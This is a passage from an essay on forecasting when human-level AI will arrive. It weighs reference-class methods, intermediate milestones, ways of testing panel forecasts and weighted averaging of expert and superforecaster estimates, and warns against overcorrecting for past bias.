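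Defenders of the outside view have several good replies. Forecasters can use projects of similar novelty and complexity when there are none of the same type. For example, nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to estimate the cost of the first one from other new and complicated plants. Forecasters can also split the problem up, since building data centres, connecting them to the grid and persuading companies to adopt new software all have precedents, even if human-level AI does not.

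A third reply is that familiar projects can set a minimum for the risk of a new one. A Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power stations, which no country had done on that scale. Consultants had put the risk of an overrun below the usual risk for roads and railways. The official thought it absurd that people would be better at predicting a new task lasting decades than one they had practised for centuries. Sweden adopted the road and rail figures as a minimum, which it could raise as it learned more.

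We can apply the same reasoning to AI timelines. Software estimators' 90% ranges contain the truth about 65% of the time. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the ranges need to be about 1.8 times as wide to contain the truth 90% of the time. Suppose an AI forecaster is 90% confident that a milestone is between 2 and 10 years away. Widening that range by the same factor on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 to 18 years. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were much better calibrated than software estimators when forecasting one year ahead, so the correction may be too large for their one-year forecasts. But we would need a good argument to believe that anyone can forecast human-level AI more precisely than programmers can forecast their own next project.

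This use of the outside view seems more defensible than using it to choose a date, because people who disagree about whether AI resembles electricity or a new species can still agree that most of them are too confident.

### Intermediate milestones and other remedies

Forecasters have proposed several ways to learn more before the event happens. The most popular is to score forecasts of a series of intermediate milestones. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research.

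A chain of milestones helps a planner choose between two forecasters only if they disagree about the early ones. Suppose both give an 80% chance that AI will manage projects lasting several weeks by 2028, and both think human-level AI can't arrive by 2032 otherwise. One gives human-level AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2032 if AI reaches that milestone, and the other gives it 20%. Their overall forecasts are therefore 56% and 16%. Reaching the milestone would raise these to 70% and 20%, but it wouldn't help a planner decide which forecaster to believe.

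Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools agree in advance on questions they would answer differently, and commit to how much each result should change their minds. Suppose one school gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by a set date and another gives it 60%. If it arrives by then, that would favour the first school by only 1.5 to 1, because both expected it, while a delay would favour the second by 4 to 1. People who expect rapid progress should therefore say which delays would count against them, since a planner could learn most from those.

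Some theories make few predictions that can be checked before the event. Sempere observes that a series of conversations involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in late 2021 did not lead to a string of large bets. People who expected catastrophe often had no strong views about what would happen before it. A track record therefore can't test their theory in time, although the theory could still be right.

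Forecasts from long-running panels can also be tested before the outcome is known. The forecast a person gives today should equal the average of the forecasts they might reasonably give next year. Someone who gives a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but expects next year's news to raise it to 40%, should say 40% now. If a panel's probability for the same date rises year after year, its members are probably reacting too slowly. The test should use a fixed date, since a forecaster's median date can move later simply because another year has passed without the event.

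Sarma and colleagues say that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that this agreement strengthens the signal. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three were watching the same language models improve. One large surprise could have moved all three, so the shared shift doesn't by itself show that any of these groups of forecasters usually reacts too slowly.

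A quicker method is to ask people to predict what another group of forecasters will say in a year, and score those predictions. Sempere notes that this gives an answer in time but adds work and another step between the question and the event itself. It also rewards people for predicting changes in opinion, even when the opinion is wrong. If most forecasters underestimate AI for another year, someone who expects them to do so will score well by predicting their mistaken forecasts.

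### Averaging two forecasts

A planner who can't decide between two forecasts can average them, giving more weight to the one with the better record. Suppose AI experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 40% and superforecasters put it at 10%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 25%. If w is the weight on the experts, it is

w × 40% + (1 − w) × 10%

The weight can be the probability that the experts have the better-founded number, which gives these results:

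| Basis for the weights | Weight on AI experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 25% |
| Benchmark record, discounted for the step to human-level AI | 57% | 27% |
| Benchmark record, questions correlated at 0.5 | 83% | 35% |
| Benchmark record, questions independent | 98% | 40% |

For a new question about language-model benchmarks, a weight of around 83% would be reasonable. For human-level AI, the second row makes more sense. It shrinks the record-based weight towards equality, and the general formula is

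w = 50% + s × (record-based weight − 50%)

where s runs from 0, if the record has no bearing on the question, to 1, if it has full bearing. The earlier guess that better benchmark forecasters have a 60% chance of also having the better date corresponds to an s of 0.2. If that chance were 80%, s would be 0.6, the weight 70% and the forecast 31%. A planner who finds 60% too low can therefore see exactly what a different guess would change.

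Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for weighting AI experts against superforecasters on this question. That goes slightly too far, since the benchmark results are some evidence, but the weights those results justify are close to equal. The average also depends on which forecasters the planner includes. Adding a third who says 70%, with equal weights for all three, would raise the average from 25% to 40%, as much as treating the benchmark questions as independent did.

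### When a correction goes too far

Most groups have underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, but whether it helps to move new forecasts towards faster progress depends on how much of that bias is left. If new forecasts are too late by b years on average and a planner moves them c years earlier, the remaining bias is b − c. This is an improvement only if c is less than twice b.

Suppose forecasters used to predict waits twice as long as the real ones. They read about this and shorten their forecasts, so that for a milestone five years away they now say six years instead of ten. A planner who still halves their forecasts will get three years, which is off by two years when the unadjusted forecast was off by only one. Cantarelli and colleagues report a similar complaint about construction, where critics call these adjustments a "contingency on a contingency" because the estimators have often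 already added their own margin.

A correction can also fail when a planner applies it to a different group of forecasters. LEAP's experts forecast a score of 31% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and AI scored about 41%. The planner could correct for this by multiplying the forecast odds of solving a problem by about 1.5. But the median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse was 40%, which was almost exact, and the same correction would have raised it to about 50%.

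Forecast errors depend as much on what is being forecast as on who is forecasting. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics but overestimated how much time AI coding tools would save. Correcting a forecast for past errors is safest when the same people have made the same kind of error on many loosely related questions and have not yet changed their methods in response. Few AI forecasts meet those conditions, so planners will usually do better to apply only part of the correction and widen the range of dates.

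Overcorrecting can do harm even where the bias is well established. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using reference classes would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and would not have improved the economic results overall.
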